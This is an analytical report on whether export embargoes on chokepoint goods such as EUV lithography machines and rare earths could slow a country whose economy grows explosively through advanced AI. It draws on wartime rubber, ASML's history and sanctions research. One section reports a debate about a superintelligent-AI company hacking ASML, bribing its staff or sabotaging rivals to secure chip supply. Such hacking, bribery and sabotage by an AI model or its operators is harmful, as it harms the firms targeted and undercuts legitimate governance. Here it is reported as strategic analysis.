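The restrictions also gave other governments a reason to pay for alternatives. The Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects, by CSIS's count. The administration bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials and guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The market price averaged $69 in 2025, and at that price the government would have to pay the remaining $41. MP Materials then raised $1 billion from private lenders.

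CSIS argues that the restrictions have therefore backfired on China. That may prove right in the 2030s, but as of 2026 the evidence is mostly funding and plans. Many of the American promises are letters of intent, which do not commit the government to lend. CSIS itself accepts that China will keep significant leverage in the near term.

An earlier dispute suggests the change could be slow. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan invested $250 million in Lynas and manufacturers learned to use less of the metals. Mining spread to other countries, but Lynas did not produce dysprosium commercially until 2025. During those years, Chinese refineries sold so cheaply that competitors struggled to profit.

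China may keep more leverage by suspending its export rules than by enforcing them. A long ban would keep prices high and make foreign refineries profitable. If China instead exports cheaply under licences it can refuse at any time, investors are less willing to build those refineries.

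## How fast could a country rebuild a missing industry with advanced AI?

Without advanced AI, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry in about two years during the Second World War, while ASML took 18 years to turn its EUV lithography project into machines that made chips in volume. AI could make design far faster, but it would do less to speed up building factories, making precise parts and running tests. A country cut off from lithography machines would therefore probably still need years to make good ones.

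### Synthetic rubber in wartime

In early 1942 Japan conquered most of Southeast Asia and cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber supply. The United States had used 781,000 tons in 1941, and its stockpile peaked at only 634,000 tons in April 1942, according to Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). The country had made barely 8,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1941, most of it unsuitable for tyres, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

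The US government set a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year in January 1942 and doubled it by April. Companies built 51 plants for about $700 million. At Institute, West Virginia, where nearly 7,000 people worked around the clock at the peak of construction, three rubber units were running within seven months. The first plant for butadiene, the main ingredient, opened in early 1943. The programme delivered less than half of the 400,000 tons promised for that year, but by 1945 the country was making 756,000 tons of tyre-grade rubber a year, by ICIS's count.

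Frank Howard, a Standard Oil executive, predicted in May 1941 that large-scale production of synthetic rubber would take 24 to 30 months, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. He was about right once the US government committed itself, but the government could have started much earlier. Its advisers had recommended a 100,000-ton programme in 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the funding, doubted that the country would lose its rubber imports and cancelled the plan in February 1941. AI could shorten a delay like this only if the government acted on the AI's advice.

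The programme was quick partly because the chemistry was already known. The German company IG Farben had developed this type of rubber in 1929, and Standard Oil had acquired the American patents. Chemical companies already sold styrene, one of the rubber's two main ingredients.

The country also had plants it could convert. Butadiene can come from oil or from alcohol, and the programme originally relied on oil because it was expected to make cheaper rubber. But the oil-based plants were complex, opened late and ran below capacity. Whisky distilleries could supply alcohol right away, and turning it into butadiene took simpler equipment. According to Field, the alcohol-based plants had made three-quarters of the butadiene by June 1944.

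Users also accepted a worse product. Synthetic rubber heated up more than natural rubber when it flexed, and factories needed up to a third more labour to work with it. It cost 36 cents a pound, while natural rubber had averaged about 10 cents in peacetime, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*.

Most products still needed some natural rubber, and aircraft tyres could not use synthetic rubber at all. By the end of 1944 the stockpile of natural rubber was down to 94,000 tons, while synthetic rubber that factories could not use was piling up. Officials expected natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. A substitute that must be mixed with the original makes a stockpile last longer but doesn't end the need for imports.

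### The long development of EUV

EUV lithography had none of these advantages. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the start of American research on EUV imaging to 1981. When the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented an early image at a conference in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe it. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel committed $250 million to research at American national laboratories, hoping to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004. The group built a working prototype, but fabs did not make chips with EUV in volume until 2019.

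According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company joined the American effort to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1999, and in 2001 it assigned a small team to build its own prototype. The team shipped its first machines to two research centres in 2006. ASML delivered a production model in 2013, and chipmakers needed another six years before they could sell products made with it. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) cites estimates that the whole industry had invested over $20 billion by 2014.

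A country repeating this work could skip many of the dead ends. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to DUV. Canon worked on X-rays until 2001, and Nikon worked on electron beams until 2005. Nikon also developed a DUV machine with a shorter wavelength, which needed lenses made from a brittle crystal, but ASML's immersion machines printed finer patterns more cheaply.

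Some of the delay also came from a lack of money or urgency. Fabs kept finding ways to print finer patterns with DUV, so they could wait for EUV. ASML was so short of cash in 2012 that it sold shares to its three largest customers. A government facing an embargo would presumably pay whatever it had to.

But ASML spent 13 of its 18 years working on the machine after it had shipped a prototype. The early machines were slow and kept breaking down. From about 2014, engineers from ASML and TSMC worked side by side until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. They redesigned the tin-droplet generator and how the laser hit each droplet. The new droplets were half the size but gave the same amount of light, so less tin built up on the mirror. The teams could only learn how quickly the mirror deteriorated by running the machine.

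ASML's newest type of EUV machine is also taking years to reach high-volume manufacturing, even though ASML and the machine's first users already had experience with EUV. ASML shipped the first one in 2023. Intel already ships some processors made with this type of machine but plans high-volume manufacturing for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

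### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

A new fab takes years even when its owner already knows the process and can buy every machine. TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. It planned to start construction in 2021, begin production in 2024 and process 20,000 wafers a month. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, volume production began in late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of the project, dates volume production to early 2025 and attributes part of the delay to a shortage of workers. Either way, volume production began about four and a half years after the announcement.

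The second fab is taking about as long. TSMC had started building it by December 2022, when it expected production to begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The building is now complete, but volume production is not due until 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that TSMC would start moving equipment in during the last quarter of the year.

Money has not been the main constraint at TSMC's Arizona site. TSMC says planned investment there has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. The site now supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

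Robots could have relieved the worker shortage. But TSMC could bring in experienced staff from Taiwan and buy machines from ASML, which a country under embargo could not do.

### Which steps could AI shorten?

A programme to replace ASML's machines would have six main kinds of work, though engineers would move back and forth between them.

| Work | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
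|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulations, drawings and control software | Measuring how real materials behave |
| Experiment | Choosing tests and interpreting results | Building test equipment and running it |
| Precision manufacture | Planning the work and controlling machine tools | Polishing, coating and measuring mirrors |
| Assembly | Directing workers and robots | Waiting for the last missing part |
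| Tuning | Finding the causes of faults | Running the machine long enough for faults to appear |
| Yield learning | Tracing defects to particular steps | Moving test wafers through the fab |

Design is the easiest part to speed up because most of it happens on computers. Since 2020, Google has used AI to arrange the components on its AI chips, which takes hours instead of the weeks or months engineers needed. There is much less evidence that AI speeds up the physical work. The chip-fab engineer quoted earlier expected even capable humanoid robots to speed up advanced chip production only slightly at first.

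Forethought is more optimistic about manual work in general. It estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. Workers would become twice as productive, companies would run three times as well, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. The first two gains come mainly from bringing average workers and companies up to the level of the best. Companies like Zeiss are probably close to that level already, so to achieve similar gains there, AI would have to improve on the best existing methods.

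Precision manufacture also depends on scarce equipment. To make EUV mirrors, a country would first need instruments that could detect errors smaller than an atom. If it had only one, it could measure only one mirror at a time, however quickly AI analysed the measurements. Building more instruments would also take time.

Learning to raise chip yields is slow because a wafer can take up to six months to finish. At that pace, six rounds of improvement would take three years if each round had to wait for finished wafers from the one before. Engineers can shorten this by testing a few layers at a time or by trying many variations at once. AI could plan those tests well enough that three rounds would be enough, which would cut the wait to a year and a half.

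Durability tests are also hard to speed up. The surest way to find out whether a mirror lasts a year is to run it for a year. Engineers can shorten the test by exposing the mirror to more light and tin than usual, but they may then miss faults that develop slowly.

### How much would the slow steps matter?

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl devised for computers that split up a calculation, shows how much the slow steps limit the total gain:

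T = T0 × (p/s + 1 − p)

T0 is the original length of the programme and T is its new length. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.

If a programme would take ten years at human speed and AI makes 70 percent of the work a hundred times faster, seven years of work takes less than a month. The other three years are unaffected, so the programme still takes about three years. The table shows how long the programme would take if AI sped up a different share of the work.

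| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Once AI works ten times as fast as people, extending it to more of the work often saves more time than making it faster still. If AI does 70 percent of the work, raising its speed from 10 to 100 times that of people saves about seven months. Raising its share of the work to 90 percent while keeping its speed at 10 times saves almost two years.

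Nobody knows what share of lithography development AI could speed up. ASML's history does not settle the question, because the 13 years after the first prototype included both long tests and redesigns that AI could have finished sooner. The share would also grow if AI could simulate tin plasma accurately, because engineers could then skip many experiments.

The slow work could also speed up somewhat. Robots can work nights and weekends, and a government can pay for duplicate equipment. According to Forethought, a complex factory often takes more than a year to build, but some very ambitious projects have taken less. If a country did the slow 30 percent of the programme twice as fast, the total would fall from three years to about 19 months. To finish in six months, it would have to do that part seven times as fast.

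### Could an AI leader bypass ASML in six months?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks it could. He debated the question in 2025 with Tom Davidson, whose article on outgrowing the world had started the discussion. They imagined an American company that had superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) and led its rivals by about six months.

Kokotajlo suggested that if ASML refused to cooperate, the company could buy it, hack it to steal its data, or bribe its employees to change sides. The company could also offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to sell to it instead, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Kokotajlo considered ASML close to the hardest case, since robots and raw materials come from many more companies.

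Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest companies to bypass but thought doing so would take many months. He doubted hacking would work, because chip companies expect it and keep their secrets on offline computers or in people's heads. Buying from ASML's suppliers would be slow because ASML had built up its production using many years of their output. Even if AI used the parts far more efficiently, it would take months to catch up. Davidson therefore expected the AI company to work with ASML, which could otherwise wait and deal with a rival.

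The disagreement about time is fairly small, since six months could also count as "many months". Neither estimated how long each step would take. Both also assumed AI that could outthink the world's best engineers, while the growth models in earlier sections don't require AI that capable.

An embargo would rule out two of Kokotajlo's suggestions. Germany would not let Zeiss sell mirrors to the company at any price, and the Dutch government would presumably block a takeover of ASML. The company could still try to steal data or recruit staff, but China's experience suggests these methods do not replace the missing knowledge quickly. An ASML engineer once told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that the Chinese company could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Works in Progress reports that Chinese competitors have systematically tried to hire former ASML engineers,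 and that at least one former employee illegally handed over company information. None of this appears to have narrowed the gap, although China now has a prototype EUV machine.

Superintelligent AI might learn much more from the same documents than human engineers can. But the country would still have to make the mirrors itself, and then produce enough of them for dozens of machines. On present evidence, Davidson's "many months" looks too short for a country that has lost access to both ASML and its suppliers.

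Kokotajlo also described a way to avoid the problem altogether. Superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines within three months by running experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world. He put the chance of this between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. Past industrial programmes are little help in judging this scenario, and a country under embargo might have only its own laboratories.

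### Could a country do without EUV?

The most dependable alternative is to make more chips at older process nodes. As with the decision to make rubber from alcohol, the country would use equipment that already worked and accept a worse product. Works in Progress notes that making a 5-nanometre chip without EUV might take as many as 100 patterning steps, about three times as many as a 7-nanometre chip. If 1 percent of chips were lost at each step, as assumed earlier, only 37 percent would survive, about half as many as at 7 nanometres. A country might therefore do better to stop at 7 nanometres, or at a much older node, and build more fabs.

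Binder's calculations suggested that growth could still be explosive even if computing became much more expensive. But the country would need more DUV machines, and the United States would first have to develop its own. That should be easier than developing an EUV machine, because DUV light can pass through lenses and does not require a plasma.

New light sources would solve a smaller part of the problem. The American start-up xLight is developing a particle accelerator that would supply EUV light, and in December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. A source like this could replace the tin droplets and the German laser, but not the mirrors or the rest of the machine.

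Another American start-up, Substrate, announced in October 2025 that it was using a particle accelerator to print patterns with X-rays. According to VerWey, IBM and NTT both abandoned an earlier form of X-ray lithography because they could not solve problems with its masks. Better materials and simulations may help, but that history is a reason to doubt that X-rays would be a quick alternative to EUV.

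Since 2023, Canon has sold a machine that presses a mould into the photoresist instead of using light to print the pattern. This method, called nanoimprint, needs neither a plasma nor EUV mirrors. The technology came from a Texas company that Canon bought in 2014, so the United States would not have to start from nothing. But the mould touches the wafer. Chipmakers originally turned to light because contact scratched and dirtied the wafer and distorted the pattern, and a nanoimprint machine has to avoid these problems thousands of times in a row.

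Electron beams can draw very fine lines without a mask, but they are slow. If an electron-beam machine took ten hours to draw one layer on a wafer, a fab would need 2,000 such machines to match a single optical machine that exposed 200 wafers an hour. Nikon gave up on a faster version, which projected the pattern through a mask, because the machine could not process enough wafers to compete with EUV.

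Commercial competitiveness would matter less to a country that could not buy EUV machines at all. If robots made electron-beam machines cheap enough, the country could run thousands of them in parallel to make up for their low speed. It would first have to learn to mass-produce the machines, and their electron sources and control electronics could become new chokepoints.

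## Would other states impose an embargo and keep it up?

A general embargo on the United States or China is unlikely unless the country first does something that alarms most of the world. Many states would profit from selling to a booming economy, and either country could veto United Nations sanctions. A chokepoint embargo needs far fewer participants. China already faces a partial one on chipmaking tools, but a similar embargo on the United States would have to come mainly from its own allies.

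### Why each state would rather let others refuse

Trade with a country growing explosively could be very profitable, and a state that joined an embargo would give up that income. Forethought expects American AI companies to supply the thinking while countries like Germany supply factories, workers and materials. If several AI companies competed for the same German factories, the factory owners might keep most of the gains.

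Suppose trading with the leader is worth 10 units to a state, and limiting the leader's growth is worth 15 because the state would keep influence it would otherwise lose. The state is one of many sellers of ordinary goods, so its choice doesn't affect whether the embargo succeeds. The table shows what the state gets in each case.

| This state's choice | If the others refuse to sell | If the others trade |
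|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell | 15 | 0 |
| Trade | 25 | 10 |

In both columns, the state does better by trading. But if every state trades, each gets 10, while each would get 15 if they all refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of collective-action problem.

A state that feared the leader more would still do better by trading. If checking the leader's growth were worth 100 to it instead of 15, it would get 100 by joining the embargo and 110 by trading while the others refused. By refusing to trade, it would still lose 10 without affecting the leader's growth.

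If an embargo needs every supplier to take part, a single seller can break it, and the 25 in the table falls to 10. Fear that another state will sell then starts to matter. A state does better by refusing to sell if it trusts the others to refuse too, but it gets nothing if another state sells. If restraining the leader is worth 15, the state should refuse only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that all the others will refuse. If it is worth 100, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough.

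That kind of trust is easier in a small group. If each state is 90 percent likely to keep up the embargo, a member of a three-state group can expect both partners to do so with 81 percent probability. In a group of 20, the probability that the other 19 all keep it up is only 14 percent.

The Netherlands is the only seller of complete EUV machines, so it would not have to trust another seller to refuse as well. But it would bear most of the losses from refusing, while every state that feared the leader would share the benefit. Other states could compensate the Dutch. A powerful organiser could also punish sellers that did not refuse, and in the table any penalty above 10 makes refusing the better choice in both columns. The United States has organised most of the embargoes described below, so it is unclear who would organise one against it.

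Small states might also fear that, after a successful embargo, other members of their bloc would leave them behind. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks, however, that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together.

### The timing problem

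Other states have the most leverage before the leader has built its own replacements for imports. At that stage, however, they have little evidence that growth will become explosive. A government could estimate the benefit of joining an embargo like this:

Expected benefit = chance of explosive growth × chance that an embargo would stop it × loss avoided

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the state would lose 100 units if it were left behind and that its gains from trade rise as the leader's economy grows.

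| Stage | Chance of explosive growth | Chance that an embargo would stop it | Expected benefit of refusing | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 10 |
| First signs | 30% | 60% | 18 | 20 |
| Boom under way | 90% | 10% | 9 | 40 |

In this example, refusing to trade never leaves a state better off, even if its refusal would be decisive. If the gain from trading stayed at 10, refusing would leave the state better off only at the first signs of a boom.

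Most governments probably think they are in the top row. The typical economist still forecasts American growth of about 2.5 percent a year, and a year or two of faster growth could look like an ordinary boom.

Export-control procedures are slow too. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international agreement on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Adding an item to the Arrangement's control lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. In three years, an economy that doubled every year would grow to eight times its original size.

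Governments could avoid the timing problem by restricting exports early for some other reason. The American controls on China, for example, have a mainly military stated purpose. If China later started to grow explosively, part of an embargo would already be in place. But early controls encourage the target to make its own substitutes. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the less the United States exports to China, the less leverage it keeps. It also reports that since December 2025 China has required its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment at home.

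### Who holds leverage?

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how states turn trade into power. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's, so a break in trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but a minor nuisance for Germany. Hirschman called the resulting power the "influence effect". Eichengreen explains that a dominant state could arrange its trade so that any disruption hurt its partners more than itself.

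On this view, leverage depends on which side could better manage without the other. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. That fits the events of 2025, when the United States made concessions to get rare-earth magnets.

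Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at whole networks, such as the global payments system. In these networks, a few hubs often come to handle most of the connections. A state that controls a hub can use it to spy on others (the "panopticon" effect) or to cut them off (the "chokepoint" effect). They argue that to do this, the state needs effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that are able and willing to use it.

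The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition for EUV machines but only partly meets the second. CSIS found that American allies can generally require licences for particular goods but have no real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology. In early 2025 no ally had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a blacklist like the American one, although Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list that June. China, by contrast, has passed at least five laws since 2020 that give it powers similar to those of the United States. CSIS doesn't think weak laws fully explain why allies have done less, since allies have not used all the powers they have.

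Hirschman's test also makes the chokepoint states look weaker than their market shares suggest. Japan could deny either country EUV photoresist, but it depends on China for rare earths and on the United States for defence. In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to form thin films on chips. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China calls this a provisional anti-dumping measure. It followed almost a year of tension over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

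### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War. Hufbauer and his co-authors gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning states got what they wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that outcome. They counted an episode as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

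By this measure, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time. The rate was about half when the goal was a modest policy change and 31 percent when it was to weaken the target's military power.

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that the true success rate of sanctions was below 5 percent. He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had never given in. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and found three too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape was testing whether sanctions could work alone, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped.

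Neither figure is strong evidence about an embargo on an AI leader. Most of the sanctions in the data were meant to change a government's behaviour, whereas this embargo could succeed without any concession if it stopped the leader from building more fabs. The targets were also usually much smaller than the countries sanctioning them.

Iraq is the best example of a general embargo. The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. By December, the CIA estimated that the embargo had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out.

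Nearly every state can join an embargo within days, at least against a small country that has invaded its neighbour. The United States or China, however, could veto a Security Council embargo against itself. There might also be no invasion to react to, since, as Forethought points out, a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

### The Cold War precedent

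The United States and its allies ran the longest chokepoint embargo, restricting sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. The committee had no founding treaty and made decisions unanimously. Members kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods that they would not sell to those countries without its approval.

The United States gave its allies a strong reason to take part. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold listed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, which Western Europe badly needed. As Europe recovered, its governments wanted more trade with the East, and in 1954 CoCom cut its lists sharply. Members had adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union during the Korean War, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members soon did the same.

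CoCom probably lasted as long as it did because it began asking its members to give up less trade. When the United States asked them to give up more, they refused. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

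Companies broke the rules too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan secretly sold the Soviet Union large milling machines with Norwegian control systems. American officials believed this equipment helped to make Soviet submarine propellers quieter. The sales did not become public until 1987.

The Soviet Union fell far behind the West in computing during the decades of the CoCom embargo. Central planning would have held it back anyway, so nobody knows how much of the gap the embargo caused.

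### Leaks to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than 30 governments restricted sales of chips and other technology to Russia. They included the United States, the European Union's members, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together make nearly all advanced chips. But China, India and Turkey did not join.

Restricted goods soon reached Russia through third countries. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped in 2022, and traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western-branded chips. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, calculated that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but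 it shrank by about 1 percent.

The restrictions did make goods more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of restricted goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other customers. An economy growing explosively could easily afford such a price rise on a small input. In the earlier example of the special tool, even a tenfold price increase cut growth only from 60 to 55 percent a year.

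Lithography machines would be much harder to smuggle than chips. An EUV machine fills dozens of freight containers and needs regular servicing. Photoresist is easy to hide, but smugglers would have to keep delivering it because it expires within about a year. Russia's experience is therefore a good guide to how well an embargo on finished chips would work, but an embargo on the machines that make them would probably work better.

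### How the Dutch and Japanese joined the chip controls

When the United States restricted sales of its own tools in October 2022, an American official told Reuters that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries didn't join.

Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, joined in 2023 after months of American pressure. Japan decided to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool, which Taipei Times (2023) reported would include all immersion lithography machines. The Dutch government issued similar rules for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that June. Neither government had to pass a new law, because Japan used its 1949 trade law and the Netherlands used an EU rule that lets members restrict goods for public security. Both governments restricted goods outside the Wassenaar lists, although *New Momentum, Old Problems* says they cannot.

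China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this". The Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones, so toolmakers in those countries could sell China equipment that American companies could not. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that China spent $38 billion with the five biggest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and supplied 39 percent of their revenue. As the United States tightened its rules on American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold much more to restricted Chinese companies, according to SpaceWar. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) accuses allied companies of "backfilling", or replacing the American tools that China can no longer buy.

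This looks like the situation in the payoff table, where some states gain sales while another refuses to sell. But Chinese companies were also stockpiling tools before the rules tightened, so the figures overstate how much business moved from American sellers to Dutch and Japanese ones.

In 2026, the most important difference between American export controls and those of the Netherlands and Japan is over servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while American toolmakers cannot. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think these machines would stop within a year without service. ChinaTalk is doubtful, because many of the service engineers are Chinese and could change employers. Replacing worn-out parts would be harder, especially for lithography machines.

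Some members of Congress want to force the allies to go further, though their bill, the MATCH Act, would have the United States negotiate first. The U.S. House version (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) gives allies 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the Senate version gives them 150. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on the allies' tools, on the basis that they contain American technology. In an economy that doubled every year, output would rise by 58 percent during a 240-day wait.

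The Dutch government has fought the US bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year. Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and the government would consider countermeasures if it passed, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. In December an American senator said the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

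The Dutch still support some controls. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). ASML has also never sold an EUV machine to China. That part of the embargo has held because it depends on one company, and because ASML can sell every EUV machine it makes to other customers. Refusing to sell DUV machines to China costs the Dutch more and gives Japanese companies a chance to take the business.

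### Would China or the United States be the easier target?

A chokepoint embargo on China would mostly extend existing export controls. The United States already coordinates these controls, the Netherlands and Japan have working licence systems, and several supplier countries see China as a military threat. If China began to grow explosively, these governments might accept losses that they now reject.

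The main obstacles would be the cost and China's ability to retaliate. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 percent in the United States, and every chokepoint state needs Chinese minerals. These states' leverage may also be shrinking. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) reports that Japan's five largest makers of chip equipment sold 10 percent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first such fall, which Nikkei Asia attributed to China's support for its own toolmakers. A general embargo would be far harder to arrange, since China is the largest trading partner of more than 100 countries.

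An embargo on the United States would have almost no existing alliance or export-control system to build on. The Netherlands and Germany are its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with it, and Taiwan relies on it for weapons. The United States also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, so it could block any attempt to use the arrangement against it.

The payoffs would also differ. Japan and Taiwan might prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China. If slowing American growth made Chinese dominance more likely, a successful embargo could leave them worse off, and they would keep selling to the United States even if they were sure that everyone else would refuse.

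That could change if the allies came to see the United States itself as a danger. ChinaTalk lists American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO among their recent grievances. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, lets it restrict exports to a country that uses trade to pressure its members. But using it to withhold EUV machines would be drastic, because ASML would lose its American customers and could lose the light sources it makes in California.

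China could act alone against the United States by stopping sales of magnets, battery materials and solar cells. This would slow the building of robots and power supplies more than chipmaking. To stop both, China and America's allies would have to cooperate closely, and each would have reason to fear that the other would make a separate deal with the United States.

Hufbauer and co-authors found that sanctions succeeded more often against friendly countries than against enemies, partly because friends have more trade to lose. American allies might therefore gain more by threatening an embargo than by imposing one. The Dutch government, for example, could ask for guaranteed access to American AI in return for continued sales of EUV machines.

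## What could the leading country offer or threaten in return?

The leader could offer its suppliers a share of a boom they could not create alone. It could also threaten to withhold its AI, market, finance or military protection. The United States has more of this leverage over the main chip suppliers than China does, but its threats work better for stopping a company from selling to China than for making it sell to the United States.

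### How would the leader and a supplier divide the gains?

Suppose an AI leader needs machines that only one toolmaker can supply. If they make a deal, they earn 100 units between them over the next year. Without a deal, the leader earns 20 by using its existing chips, and the toolmaker earns 10 from other customers. The deal therefore creates an extra 70. In the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, two equally skilled bargainers split the extra amount evenly:

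Leader's income = L + ½(V − L − T)

V is what the leader and the toolmaker earn together with a deal, while L and T are what each would earn without one. The leader gets 55 and the toolmaker gets the other 45.

If a rival AI developer will be ready in six months, the toolmaker could wait and let the two developers bid against each other. It would earn 5 from its other customers in the first half of the year. In the second half, each developer could earn 50 with the machines but only 10 without them, so each would bid up to 40 for an exclusive deal. Waiting would bring the toolmaker 45, so the leader would have to offer more than that to get the machines now.

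| Situation | Leader without a deal | Toolmaker without a deal | Leader with a deal | Toolmaker with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Rival ready in six months | 20 | 45 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Rival ready in six months, but the leader can block all the toolmaker's other sales | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| No rival, and the leader can build its own machines in six months | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

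The rival raises the toolmaker's income from 45 to 62.5, even though the toolmaker never sells to the rival. Davidson had this advantage in mind when he argued that ASML could wait and deal with a rival. He accepted that ASML would lose the advantage if the leader could hold back every other developer for years, for example by sabotage, and thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Building its own machines would help the leader even more, but would probably take years rather than six months.

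The two also disagreed about what a payment would be worth. Davidson thought suppliers could use the money to buy advanced AI and new machines. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would sell only its second-best technology. A cautious toolmaker might therefore ask for access to the leader's AI instead of cash. It would also want to keep control of servicing its machines, because the leader could break its promises more easily once it no longer needed that help.

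A government may care about more than the toolmaker's profit. Suppose there is no rival, and the Dutch government values slowing the leader at 80 units. Without a deal, the two sides together get 110 units, including the 80. With a deal, they get only 100, so no payment from the leader could make both sides better off. In this example, the leader can buy its way out of an embargo only if the government values slowing it at less than 70 units.

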